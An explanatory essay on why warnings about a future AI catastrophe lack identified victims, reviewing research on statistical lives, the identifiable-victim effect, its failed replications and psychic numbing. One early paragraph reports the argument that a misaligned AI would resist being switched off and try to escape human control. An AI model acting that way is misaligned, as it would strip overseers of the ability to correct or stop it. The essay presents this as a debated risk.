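# Mobilizing public concern about an AI catastrophe that has no victims yet

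## What it means for a catastrophe to have no victims yet

Over the past few years a growing number of AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned the public about an AI catastrophe, a future event in which advanced AI kills very many people or leaves humanity permanently without control, up to and including extinction. They want legislators and voters to act before this happens. They therefore have no survivors or bereaved families to bring to a committee hearing, whereas an anti-smoking campaigner can bring a man with lung cancer. Parents whose children died by suicide after long chatbot conversations have testified before the US Congress, but they described a present-day AI harm, meaning an injury or loss already attributed to systems in use, rather than the catastrophe that the warnings are about.

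Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Researchers who expect a catastrophe generally argue that nobody yet knows how to ensure that training gives such a system the goals its developers intended. A system with other goals, they argue, could pursue almost any of them more effectively if people couldn't switch it off, so it would have a reason to escape human control, and a capable enough system might succeed. Doubters dispute different steps in this argument. Some doubt that skill at mathematics or code will turn into power over the physical world, some think ordinary training will produce systems that largely follow instructions, and some expect failures to come early and be small enough for people to correct. Estimates therefore vary widely. The legal publication Lawfare cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500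 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extinction-level event caused by AI, and a tenth of respondents gave 25% or more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of the field, has said more than 50%. All of these estimates are judgments, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

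### Schelling's individual and statistical lives

Most work on why victims matter starts from the distinction between individual and statistical lives that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". An individual life is that of a known person who needs help now, while a statistical life is that of someone whose identity the decision-maker doesn't know when deciding. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) repeats the illustration that made the essay famous. When a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers swamp the post office with coins for her. But when a report comes out that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise a little, hardly anyone sheds a tear or writes a check.

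Schelling was trying to solve a problem for economists, not to help campaigners. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces that problem to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND analysts finished a huge calculation of the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. They had given the lives of aircrews zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them, and the calculation favored sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists then argued for years about how to put lives and dollars into one equation.

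Schelling avoided asking what a life is worth by asking what a small reduction in risk is worth to the people who bear it. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air lowers each of a million residents' risk of premature death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points, so the city can expect two fewer deaths. Government agencies around the world now use this method to value safety measures. It works by leaving out any particular person, but a campaigner would most like to have a particular person to describe.

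The puzzle is easiest to see with small numbers. Compare one person who will certainly die without help with 100 people who each face a 1% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is the number of people multiplied by the probability: 1 × 1 = 1 for the lone person, and 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the group. On paper they are equally bad. People tend to treat them differently all the same, and Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, list four possible reasons, which they take from earlier work by Jenni and Loewenstein:

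- The lone person can be vivid, with a face and a family.
- Her death is certain, and people dislike a sure loss more than they like an equivalent gain.
- Her misfortune has already struck, so there may be someone to blame for it.
- Whoever rescues her saves one out of one, where a rescuer of the group saves one out of 100.

Experimenters have had difficulty separating identification from description, since almost anything that identifies a person also tells the donor something about her. Small and Loewenstein therefore define the two separately. A victim is identified once it is settled who the victim is, even if the public never learns a name or sees a face. Victims are statistical when a number of people are expected to be harmed but nobody can say which ones.

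The risks to the group of 100 can be independent or shared, and this difference also matters a good deal for AI. If the risks are independent, so that one person's death has no bearing on anyone else's, the chance that nobody dies is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one death is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. With a million such people, the death toll would be very close to 10,000. Now suppose the same 100 people are on a single aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing and no chance of survivors. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

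Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to favor identified people over statistical ones. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) connects the preference with a habit of spending on treatment ahead of prevention. Żuradzki describes a dispute over AIDS budgets in Africa in which Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for prevention, on the grounds that it does more good per dollar and that a statistical life is as real as any other. Others, including Johann Frick, replied that people who are sick now have a special claim, even if honoring it saves fewer lives overall. Żuradzki examines the main philosophical defenses of the preference and finds none convincing. Campaigners don't need to settle the question. If voters and legislators favor identified victims, a cause without any starts at a disadvantage, whether or not the preference is justified.

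### Three kinds of missing victim

Dangers can lack a visible victim for quite different reasons, and people tend to run these together.

Some people who smoke today will get lung cancer from it. Epidemiologists can predict fairly accurately how many, though nobody can say which ones. Each becomes an identified victim when they are diagnosed. A campaigner who wants a witness can find someone who fell ill last year.

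An asteroid strike is like the aircraft case. If no large asteroid hits Earth this century, the danger will have had no victims, named or unnamed. Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a 2016 paper about this contrast, which the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center on large-scale risks, summarizes on its site. They call lives like the smokers' predictable statistical lives and lives like the asteroid victims' unpredictable ones, and they argue that for the same expected number of deaths, society will usually protect the predictable ones more. One reason is that common methods of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. Another is that decision-makers can have rational incentives to treat a small probability as even smaller. For example, a company that would go bankrupt in any disaster above a certain size gains little by preparing for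 a bigger one. Lipsitch and his colleagues see no ethical reason for the difference and call the result a market failure. They also point out that risks which look unpredictable to one agent can become predictable when added up across a whole society. That is true of factory explosions, for example, but not of an event that could happen only once.

Extinction is even harder to campaign against because it would leave no one to testify. If an asteroid destroyed a city, survivors and victims' relatives would testify about it for decades, and the next campaign for asteroid defense would have all the witnesses it needed. Waiting for such a disaster would be a terrible strategy, but it could eventually build support for preventing another one, which would be impossible after an extinction.

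An AI catastrophe could resemble either the asteroid or the extinction. A disaster that killed ten million people would leave billions of witnesses. A permanent loss of control is stranger, because many survivors could fully understand what had happened but no longer have the power to do anything about it.

Extinction might be easier to campaign about in one respect, because everyone would be a victim and nobody has to wonder who the victims would be. Small and Loewenstein note that a disease that kills all 100 people in a group strikes people as a calamity, while 100 deaths scattered across a country disturb them much less. By that logic, the death of all humanity should be the most disturbing prospect of all, but comparing small groups with large ones doesn't show whether anyone feels that way.

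Preventing a catastrophe doesn't produce witnesses either. Żuradzki observes that after a large population is vaccinated, there may be no fact of the matter about who would otherwise have died. The doubt would be greater with AI, because supporters of a safety law that did prevent a catastrophe would struggle to show that anyone had been in danger.

### Belief, concern, salience and mobilization

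A campaign may seek belief, concern, salience and mobilization from the public, and the lack of a victim may not hurt all four equally. Belief is the judgment that a danger is real, along with an estimate of how likely it is. Concern is what people report when a pollster asks whether a risk worries them. Salience is how high an issue ranks against other issues when people vote or name important problems. Mobilization is action, such as joining a group, protesting, donating, contacting representatives, or voting on the issue. People can easily have one without the next. For example, someone can accept a 5% chance of extinction and tell a pollster that this is very worrying, but vote on the cost of rent and never write to a legislator.

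Victims probably affect belief, concern, salience and mobilization in different ways. They support belief by providing evidence. A ward full of lung cancer patients proves that the disease exists, even though it doesn't prove that cigarettes caused it. Belief in an AI catastrophe has to rest on arguments and on trust in experts, who disagree. Concern might remain quite high without victims, since pollsters raise the subject and answering takes almost no effort. Salience looks harder to achieve, because a possible disaster has to compete for attention with bills and illnesses that people already have. Mobilization may well suffer most, because patients and bereaved relatives often found the organizations and attend the meetings. Without them, a cause has to recruit people who have not yet lost anything.

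That is a fairly natural conjecture, but experiments on named victims don't test most of it, because they mainly measure gifts of money or time, and giving is a small part of mobilization.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) offers a general explanation of why societies neglect rare extreme risks. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from a shared forest or fishery until they ruin it. That damage is gradual. As fish get scarcer, prices rise, and markets and governments often respond in time, as Wiener noted in a 2005 book review that already used the title phrase. An "uncommons" risk may give no such warning before one sudden, annihilating event.

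One of the three parts of Wiener's explanation is unavailability. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall a case of it, and they cannot recall a case of something that has never happened. Unavailability most directly affects belief and concern.

Another part is mass numbing, Wiener's term for what psychologists usually call psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number harmed. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, writes that existential risks are "too massive to motivate empathetic public concern", because people tend to feel such concern for a single person. Putting a dollar value on the loss doesn't obviously help. Wiener's 2005 review describes how the American judge Richard Posner tried to do this for human extinction using statistical lives. Posner counted the 6 billion people then alive and,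 arbitrarily, 6 billion more in future generations, at a deliberately low $50,000 each, for a total of $600 trillion. At the $7 million per life that US regulators were using, the 6 billion living people alone would be valued at $42 quadrillion. Such figures can justify a budget line, since even a one-in-a-million chance of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $600 million, but it's hard to imagine them moving anyone to protest.

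The remaining part is weak deterrence, which concerns the people who create the risk more than the public. Courts make companies careful by making them pay for harm afterwards. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents an argument that frontier AI firms underinvest in safety partly because of a "judgment proof problem", meaning that a defendant could never pay the damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors using liability against AI risk, concedes that liability fails if "no one is alive to sue or be sued". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that when a system causes a smaller, related harm, its developer should pay for the uninsurable risks it took. This remedy applies only after someone has been harmed. Weil accepts that liability probably won't deter developers enough where a danger is unlikely to produce near-misses.

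Wiener predicts from this that experts will worry more than the public about uncommons risks, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar, vivid ones. In a lecture of the same title at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he made this argument and added that the best case for precaution is the impossibility of learning from experience, more than uncertainty itself.

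The account is plausible but incomplete. Wiener's own 2005 review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare and dreaded ones. So people won't necessarily neglect a danger that has no precedent, because dread can apparently partly replace the memory of past disasters. A theory of rare events also fits AI imperfectly. An AI catastrophe is hard to picture because it is unprecedented, but it isn't necessarily improbable, and if Hinton's estimate is right it is more likely than not.

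## Does a named victim move people more than a number?

In 1987 a child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and strangers sent more than $700,000 to help her. Small and Loewenstein note that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. "Baby Jessica" became a standard illustration of the identifiable-victim effect, the claimed tendency to care more about, and give more to, an identified victim than statistical victims. But one rescue can't establish the effect, because nobody also asked the same donors to fund preventive care. Psychologists ran such comparisons in the 2000s and reported large differences. Bigger studies have since found little or no difference, so the psychological evidence that a campaign needs a victim is weaker than it looked fifteen years ago.

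### The experiments that made the effect famous

In their first experiment, Small and Loewenstein varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen when the giver decided how much to give. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then took the tokens back from half of them at random. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. Nearly the same share of each group gave nothing, so choosing the recipient first seems to have led givers to give more without increasing the number of givers.

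In the second experiment, researchers approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh. Each person earned $5 for filling in a survey, then read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them for the next house or that it would choose one later. Neither version said which family. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. This gap was smaller than in the first experiment and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

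In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested realistic charity appeals. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children. Half the letters had a picture and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger. The other half gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

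Some participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. The researchers wanted to know whether people who knew about this inconsistency would give more to the statistical victims or less to the identified one. They gave less to the identified one, and the researchers wrote that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness." After the lesson, donations averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims.

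They ran three follow-ups. In one, they reworded the lesson to say that people give less to statistics, rather than more to individuals, in case the first wording had hinted that Rokia was getting too much, but this made no difference. In another, they put the figures and Rokia's story in the same letter, and donations averaged $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the figures alone. In the last, participants gave less to Rokia if they had just done some arithmetic than if they had just described their feelings about words such as "baby", while donations to the statistical victims barely changed. The result for the combined letter, if it is right, ought to worry AI campaigners most, because someone who tells a personal story about AI and then adds that billions of people are in danger may be weakening the story's effect.

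But the two letters differed in much more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story, was only about a child and explained how the money would help her. The other letter listed bullet points about whole populations, with no picture and nothing about what a donation would do. Even a reliable gap in donations between these letters would not show which difference caused it.

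Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated some of these ingredients. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to imagine either one sick child or eight, who would die unless a hospital could raise 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child or eight. The students learned varying amounts about the children and then stated how much they would give. Their average answers, in shekels, were:

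| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the child or children were sick | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identifying details raised donations for a single child but not for the group. For the single child, only the version with a picture differed reliably from the version with no details. The results are noisy, with only about 31 students in each of the eight conditions. Learning a child's age appeared to cut the donation almost in half, which is hard to explain except by chance.

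In a second study, with 112 students, a single identified child again drew larger pledges than a single unidentified one (53 shekels against 36), and readers reported more distress. In a third study, students gave real money, an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to a group of eight identified children. This shows a preference for one victim over several, but because the comparison didn't include an unidentified child, it doesn't test whether identifying the child affected real donations.

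### Bigger samples, smaller effects

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of r = .05 between presenting an identified victim and getting help, which is statistically significant but small. The effect was most reliable with a single victim, especially when the appeal requested money and included a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the situation. Campaigners warning of an AI catastrophe that has no victims yet can meet hardly any of these conditions.

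The three largest experiments in Lee and Feeley's collection found almost no effect. One had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. When small studies report big effects and large ones report none, there is reason to suspect publication bias, because small studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the collection, corrected for this bias, and found r = 0.002, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.004. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did.

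They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of an online atlas of replication attempts, lists it as the only replication and records it as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in the outcome, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* entry lists one attempt to replicate Kogut and Ritov's result, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure too. The team kept the story of the sick children and the comparison between one child and eight, but had 1,835 American participants after exclusions, compared with 112 in the original study. Participants said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. They offered no more to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one, and no more to one child than to eight. Ratings of distress didn't follow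 the original pattern either.

One weakness of the replication is that it capped answers at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov had let people name any amount. The average answer was around $3 and many people chose the maximum, so the cap may have hidden some differences among the most generous. The scale could still detect other differences, because in a version the team had added, where the identified children were Russian, participants offered less than they did for American children.

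A broader screening of research on charitable giving reached the same conclusion. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam checked which findings hold up when other researchers test them again. About 60% of replications agreed with the original. The identifiable-victim effect failed to replicate, both in field experiments and in a registered report (a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results). The findings on asking people directly for money, matching their donations, and "unit asking" did hold up. In unit asking, a fundraiser has people consider helping one person before they decide how many to help. Its success suggests that thinking about a single person can be useful even if the person has no name.

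Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, give good reason to doubt that online participants simply click through without caring about anyone, which would stop any giving effect from replicating with them. They repeated a different set of giving experiments with 1,403 Americans from Mechanical Turk, the online platform that Majumder and colleagues had used, and found several clear effects. For example, participants preferred charities that seemed to waste less. They also preferred helping their own group by about half a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a fairly large effect for this field.

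### What a correlation of .05 means in practice

Lee and Feeley estimate a correlation of 0.05 between whether an appeal features an identified victim and how much people help. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so on this estimate, featuring an identified victim accounts for 0.25% of the differences in how much people help.

When two groups are the same size, a correlation of .05 corresponds to a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of roughly $1.90, so the expected gap would be about 19 cents. Small and colleagues reported a gap of $1.66, nearly nine times as large. If the correlation is .05 and we compare a random donor who read about an identified victim with one who read statistics, the first would give more about 53% of the time, leaving ties aside, compared with 50% if the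 appeals worked equally well. At the corrected correlation of .002, the expected gap is less than one cent.

A fundraiser might reasonably want the extra 19 cents, which would be a 16% increase on the $1.17 raised with statistics, and a photograph costs little. An effect of r = .05 is also not unusually low for this field. *What works to increase charitable donations* (2022), a review of 21 earlier reviews, reports an average effect of r = .08 for fundraising techniques and lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the better-supported ones. But that review came out before the two failed replications, and Bekkers and colleagues warn that meta-analyses of only published studies are likely to overstate effects.

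The replications don't prove that the effect is zero. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 1,570 people in each of two groups, and Majumder and colleagues had 1,835 spread over eight. The upper limit in the repeat of the Rokia experiment, 0.3% of the variation, is just high enough to include Lee and Feeley's 0.25%. So the new experiments rule out effects near the original size, but the argument for an effect close to zero rests mostly on the bias correction and the very large studies. The true average is probably between zero and a correlation of .05. A few kinds of appeal may have a larger effect, but nobody has yet shown reliably which ones.

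Neither replication repeated Small and Loewenstein's original manipulation, in which donors learned nothing about the recipient except that the recipient had already been chosen. The purest evidence for an effect of identity therefore still comes only from two fairly small experiments from 2003.

### Donating to a stranger and supporting a law

Someone can give $3 to a hungry child without wanting the government to do anything, so even if naming a victim greatly increased donations, that would be weak evidence that it increases support for regulation.

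Some older research suggests that individual stories can be worse at mobilizing concern. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programs more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. One possible reason is that a story about an individual leads the audience to ask what that person did wrong. In an earlier experiment, Hart had people read about the threat climate change poses to either one polar bear or many. Those who read about many bears supported climate policy more, but they were no more willing to change their own habits.

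Hart, Lane and Chinn suspected that the donation studies and the policy studies disagreed because they measured different outcomes, so they measured those outcomes together. In their first study, 924 Americans read an appeal about one poor single mother, five of them, millions of them, or one alongside the millions. The researchers asked about feelings, donations, support for bills in Congress, and willingness to volunteer, which included writing to a member of Congress and joining a march. The number of mothers made no significant difference to any of these responses.

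Their second study, with 1,085 people, used an appeal much closer to the Rokia letter but removed the mismatches. The texts for one child and for many were nearly identical, and either could appear with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Again, no outcome differed significantly, including support for government aid. The outcomes were stated intentions, not real donations or votes, and the samples were too small to exclude an effect of .05. But this is the best evidence available on political outcomes, and it shows no sign that focusing on one person helps or hurts a campaign.

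The victims' location did matter in the first study. Participants felt more strongly about American mothers than Kenyan ones, were more willing to volunteer, and gave far more support to bills that would help them. Majumder and colleagues also found a weaker response to Russian children, and Chan and Feldman found a difference of half a standard deviation. Together, these results suggest that group loyalty is a much more dependable influence than identifying a victim. This might help people who warn of an AI catastrophe, because they can't name a victim but can truthfully tell an audience in Ohio that its own members would be among the dead. No experiment in this literature shows whether that works for a danger that hasn't arrived.

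### A test with stories about AI

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested this effect for AI risks in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, using ChatGPT for the first drafts. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

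Concern rose whichever story people read, but it ended up slightly higher among those who read about an individual, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale (b = −.06, where the minus sign means that the statistical version left people less concerned than the individual one did). Chance is a possible but not very likely explanation for the gap (p = .016). The bigger problem for anyone planning a campaign is that a shift of 0.06 points is barely noticeable, and the test doesn't show how long it lasted or whether it led anyone to act.

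Ward and colleagues also asked people how vivid they found the stories and ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another factor. About 0.04 of the 0.06 points passed through vividness. The remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero, and a sense of control over the risk contributed almost nothing. They concluded that stories about individuals raised concern because people found them more vivid.

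According to one of the post's captions, readers rated the stories about individuals as less vivid than the statistical ones, which contradicts the main text. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the reported coefficients fit the explanation only if the individual stories were more vivid.

A more serious limitation of the mediation result is that the researchers measured vividness but didn't vary it separately from whether the victim was named. Readers might well have rated a story as vivid because it had already alarmed them. To settle this, researchers would have to compare vivid and dull accounts of named people with vivid and dull accounts of populations.

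The story that readers found most compelling described an identified victim of an AI-designed nerve agent in an imagined future, while most of the others came from news reports. This suggests that a victim doesn't have to be real to hold people's attention. But a nerve agent is also a more frightening subject than a biased camera, and we can't tell from one story whether the victim or the subject made it compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* cautioned that too much specificity seems to backfire and that people easily overgeneralize from studies like this one.

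### Is vividness the better explanation?

Campaigners would much prefer vividness to be what matters, since they can describe a future event well even without a victim.

Some of the older evidence fits the idea that a single victim moves people because the details are vivid. In Kogut and Ritov's first study, a name and an age reliably raised giving only when a picture was added. But when Jenni and Loewenstein tested possible causes of the effect in 1997, they found only weak support for vividness and strong support for the share of the endangered group that a rescuer could save. Kogut and Ritov replied that participants in that research had considered several victims in a row, which may have made the details of each less vivid. That is plausible, but it relies on their own finding about groups, which has since failed to replicate. In Hart, Lane and Chinn's second study, a photograph of a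 child did no better than a map or no image, even on measures of feeling. A photograph is about the simplest way to make an appeal more vivid, so vividness isn't a dependable way to raise concern.

Making a danger feel real may also be easier than changing what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to generate simulations, tailored to each participant, of two long-term policy risks, one involving science funding and the other satellites. The simulations made both risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Existing opinions may have limited the effect on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue and on which attitudes followed ideology more closely. If so, vivid warnings about AI should influence undecided people most, and may have less effect as the subject becomes more partisan.

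Figures and arguments can also move people. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* reports an experiment in which five appeals each raised donations above those of a control group: the testimony of an identified recipient, a philosophical argument for giving, the measured results of a cash-transfer program, and two exercises in imagining another person's point of view. Czech (2026), in a research note for fundraisers, adds that the better approach can depend on the audience, and that donors who place little weight on loyalty may respond more to an abstract appeal to principle than to a concrete story. Many of the people whom AI campaigners most need to persuade, such as legislative staff and scientists, are used to abstract arguments, but nobody has tested whether they respond to such arguments differently from the online volunteers in these experiments.

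## Why a larger death toll does not produce more feeling

Many psychologists think that very large death tolls leave people unmoved because of psychic numbing, which Wiener partly blames for the neglect of extreme risks. So if a named victim adds little to an appeal about an AI catastrophe, campaigners may not be able to make up for it by citing the death toll, even though few other causes can truthfully mention eight billion lives. Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing" in the 1960s for the way rescue workers in Hiroshima shut off their feelings so that they could keep working. Researchers now mostly apply it to people who hear about a disaster from a safe distance and do nothing.

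### Slovic's curves

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), Slovic tried to explain why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one child had ignored genocide in Rwanda and Darfur. He drew several curves relating the number of lives at stake to the value people place on saving them. Two describe how people arguably ought to value lives. On the proportional curve, every life counts equally, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. A steeper curve gives large losses extra weight because they threaten the survival of a whole society, with extinction as the extreme case.

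Slovic thinks that people's actual feelings follow a flattening curve or a collapsing one. The flattening curve comes from research on the senses. In some studies of brightness, a light that is four times as intense looks only twice as bright, because the sensation grows with the square root of the intensity. The general formula is felt value = N^β, where β is a number below 1, and the square root is the case where β = 0.5. If one death counts as one unit of feeling, the proportional and square-root curves give:

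| Deaths | Proportional curve | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 80 million | 80 million | about 8,900 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | about 89,000 |

On the square-root curve, 8 billion deaths feel only 10 times as bad as 80 million, although 100 times as many people die. The 88th death adds about a twentieth as much feeling as the first.

The true exponent could be lower. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) cite a study that found an exponent of 0.32 for how large the death tolls of wars seem to people. (They add that a war with nine times the deaths seems three times as large, but an exponent of 0.32 gives about two times.) At 0.32, 8 billion deaths would feel about 4.4 times as bad as 80 million. But when the study expressed the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is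 almost proportional. If wording can change the exponent that much, it's hard to regard numbing as a fixed limit of the mind.

On a flattening curve, extinction still feels worse than any smaller disaster, though by less than it should. The collapsing curve is far more discouraging for a campaigner, because feeling peaks at one person, starts to decline at two, and eventually falls so low that the victims are just a statistic. This fall in sympathy or help as the number of victims rises is called compassion fade, and it is the strongest form of psychic numbing. Slovic offered the collapsing curve as a conjecture, without a formula. The experiments he based it on compared one child with two or eight, far fewer than the eight billion people who would die in an extinction.

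### Refugee camps, hungry children and storks

Fetherstonhaugh and his colleagues looked for flattening by holding the number of lives saved constant and changing the number in danger. They asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees, where it would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. After the researchers excluded students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, the rest chose to send it to camps of 11,000 people 93% of the time and to camps of 250,000 people 59% of the time.

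In another study, students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds required more lives saved for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, and their median was 100 lives, so they apparently valued lives most.

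Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the studies with a total of 4,799 people in the US and the UK. The plane study replicated both times, but the refugee study didn't. In the original refugee study, 54 students compared two refugee programs with programs for jobs or roads in their own country. Each refugee program would save 4,500 people, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. If everyone in both camps is in danger, a square-root curve predicts that saving them in the small camp should feel more than five times as valuable. The original students slightly favored the small camp, but people in all three repeats favored the large one. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* entry records the overall outcome as mixed, which seems fair. How bright a lamp looks doesn't depend on the question asked about it, so whatever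 produces these results is probably not much like the perception of light.

The evidence for compassion fade is weaker. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students to give to Rokia, the girl from the Save the Children letter, to a boy named Moussa, or to both. When the money was real, 168 students gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to the pair. The researchers reported this gap as statistically significant, but it passes the usual threshold only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In a further study, 107 students gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Facial sensors recorded less activity in the muscles used for smiling as the number of children rose.

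These declines are modest, at around 12% to 14%. The much larger studies by Majumder and colleagues and by Hart and colleagues found no decline, but Butts and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies found that people help larger groups less. On balance, it is much safer to say that help does not rise in proportion to the number of victims than to say that it falls.

Some people's compassion may not fade as the number of victims grows. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, told 181 American students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of wood storks and that volunteers hoped to rebuild 450. Students who didn't call themselves environmentalists said they would give an average of $14.46 if the population was 1,100 storks and $9.49 if it was 25,000. Environmentalists offered about the same either way, $18.08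 and $19.00. A second experiment, with one named polar bear or the whole species, produced the same pattern. The stork study included only 57 environmentalists, and the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically clear for volunteering but not for donations. If the difference is real, campaigners on AI should be careful about testing messages on each other, because people who already care about extinction may find "eight billion" moving when the public they want to recruit does not.

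### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The best-known case outside the laboratory is a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015 when his family tried to cross from Turkey to Greece. By then the war in Syria had killed roughly 250,000 people, and monitoring groups had published the rising toll for years. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month before. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (Ye, Heldmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that daily donations to the fund rose 55-fold, from about 34,000 kronor in the week before newspapers printed the photograph to 1.9 million in the week after.

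In the second week donations fell to about 405,000 kronor a day, still nearly 12 times the old level. By the sixth week they were statistically indistinguishable from their level before the photograph, although refugees were still arriving in Sweden at about the same rate. Some of the response lasted longer. The number of people who signed up to give monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none had canceled by January. In Canada, where the boy's death became an election issue, the government later resettled about 40,000 Syrians. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* cites a survey in which 83% of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees said his death had influenced them at least somewhat.

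There was no comparison group, and the photograph came with front-page coverage and speeches by politicians, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from seeing one child instead of a number. But a 55-fold increase is so much larger than anything in the donation experiments that some of it must come from things those experiments leave out, such as everyone seeing the same picture on the same day. The monthly donors may matter more to a campaigner than the peak. The Red Cross already had a fund open when people started paying attention, so it could turn a few days of feeling into monthly donations.

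### Why sympathy might fail to grow

One explanation is limited attention. People can form a full impression of one person and imagine that person's situation, which they can't do for a crowd because it has no single point of view. Ye and colleagues played 20 short news stories to 21 young adults while scanning their brains. A region at the front of the brain is active when people take someone else's perspective. It responded more to stories about one person than to stories about many, even when the stories were unemotional. The sample was small and nobody had to help anyone, so the scans can't show that this difference causes people to give less.

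Another experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues supports the attention account better. Students offered 31.8 kronor to one child, 25.9 to two unrelated children and 20.0 to eight, but they offered 32.1 when the eight appeared in a single photograph as one family. Each condition had only about 26 students, so the experiment needs repeating. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes related work by Dunn and Ashton-James, who found that pictures of 500 dead people sadden viewers more than pictures of 15, but that the numbers alone don't have this effect.

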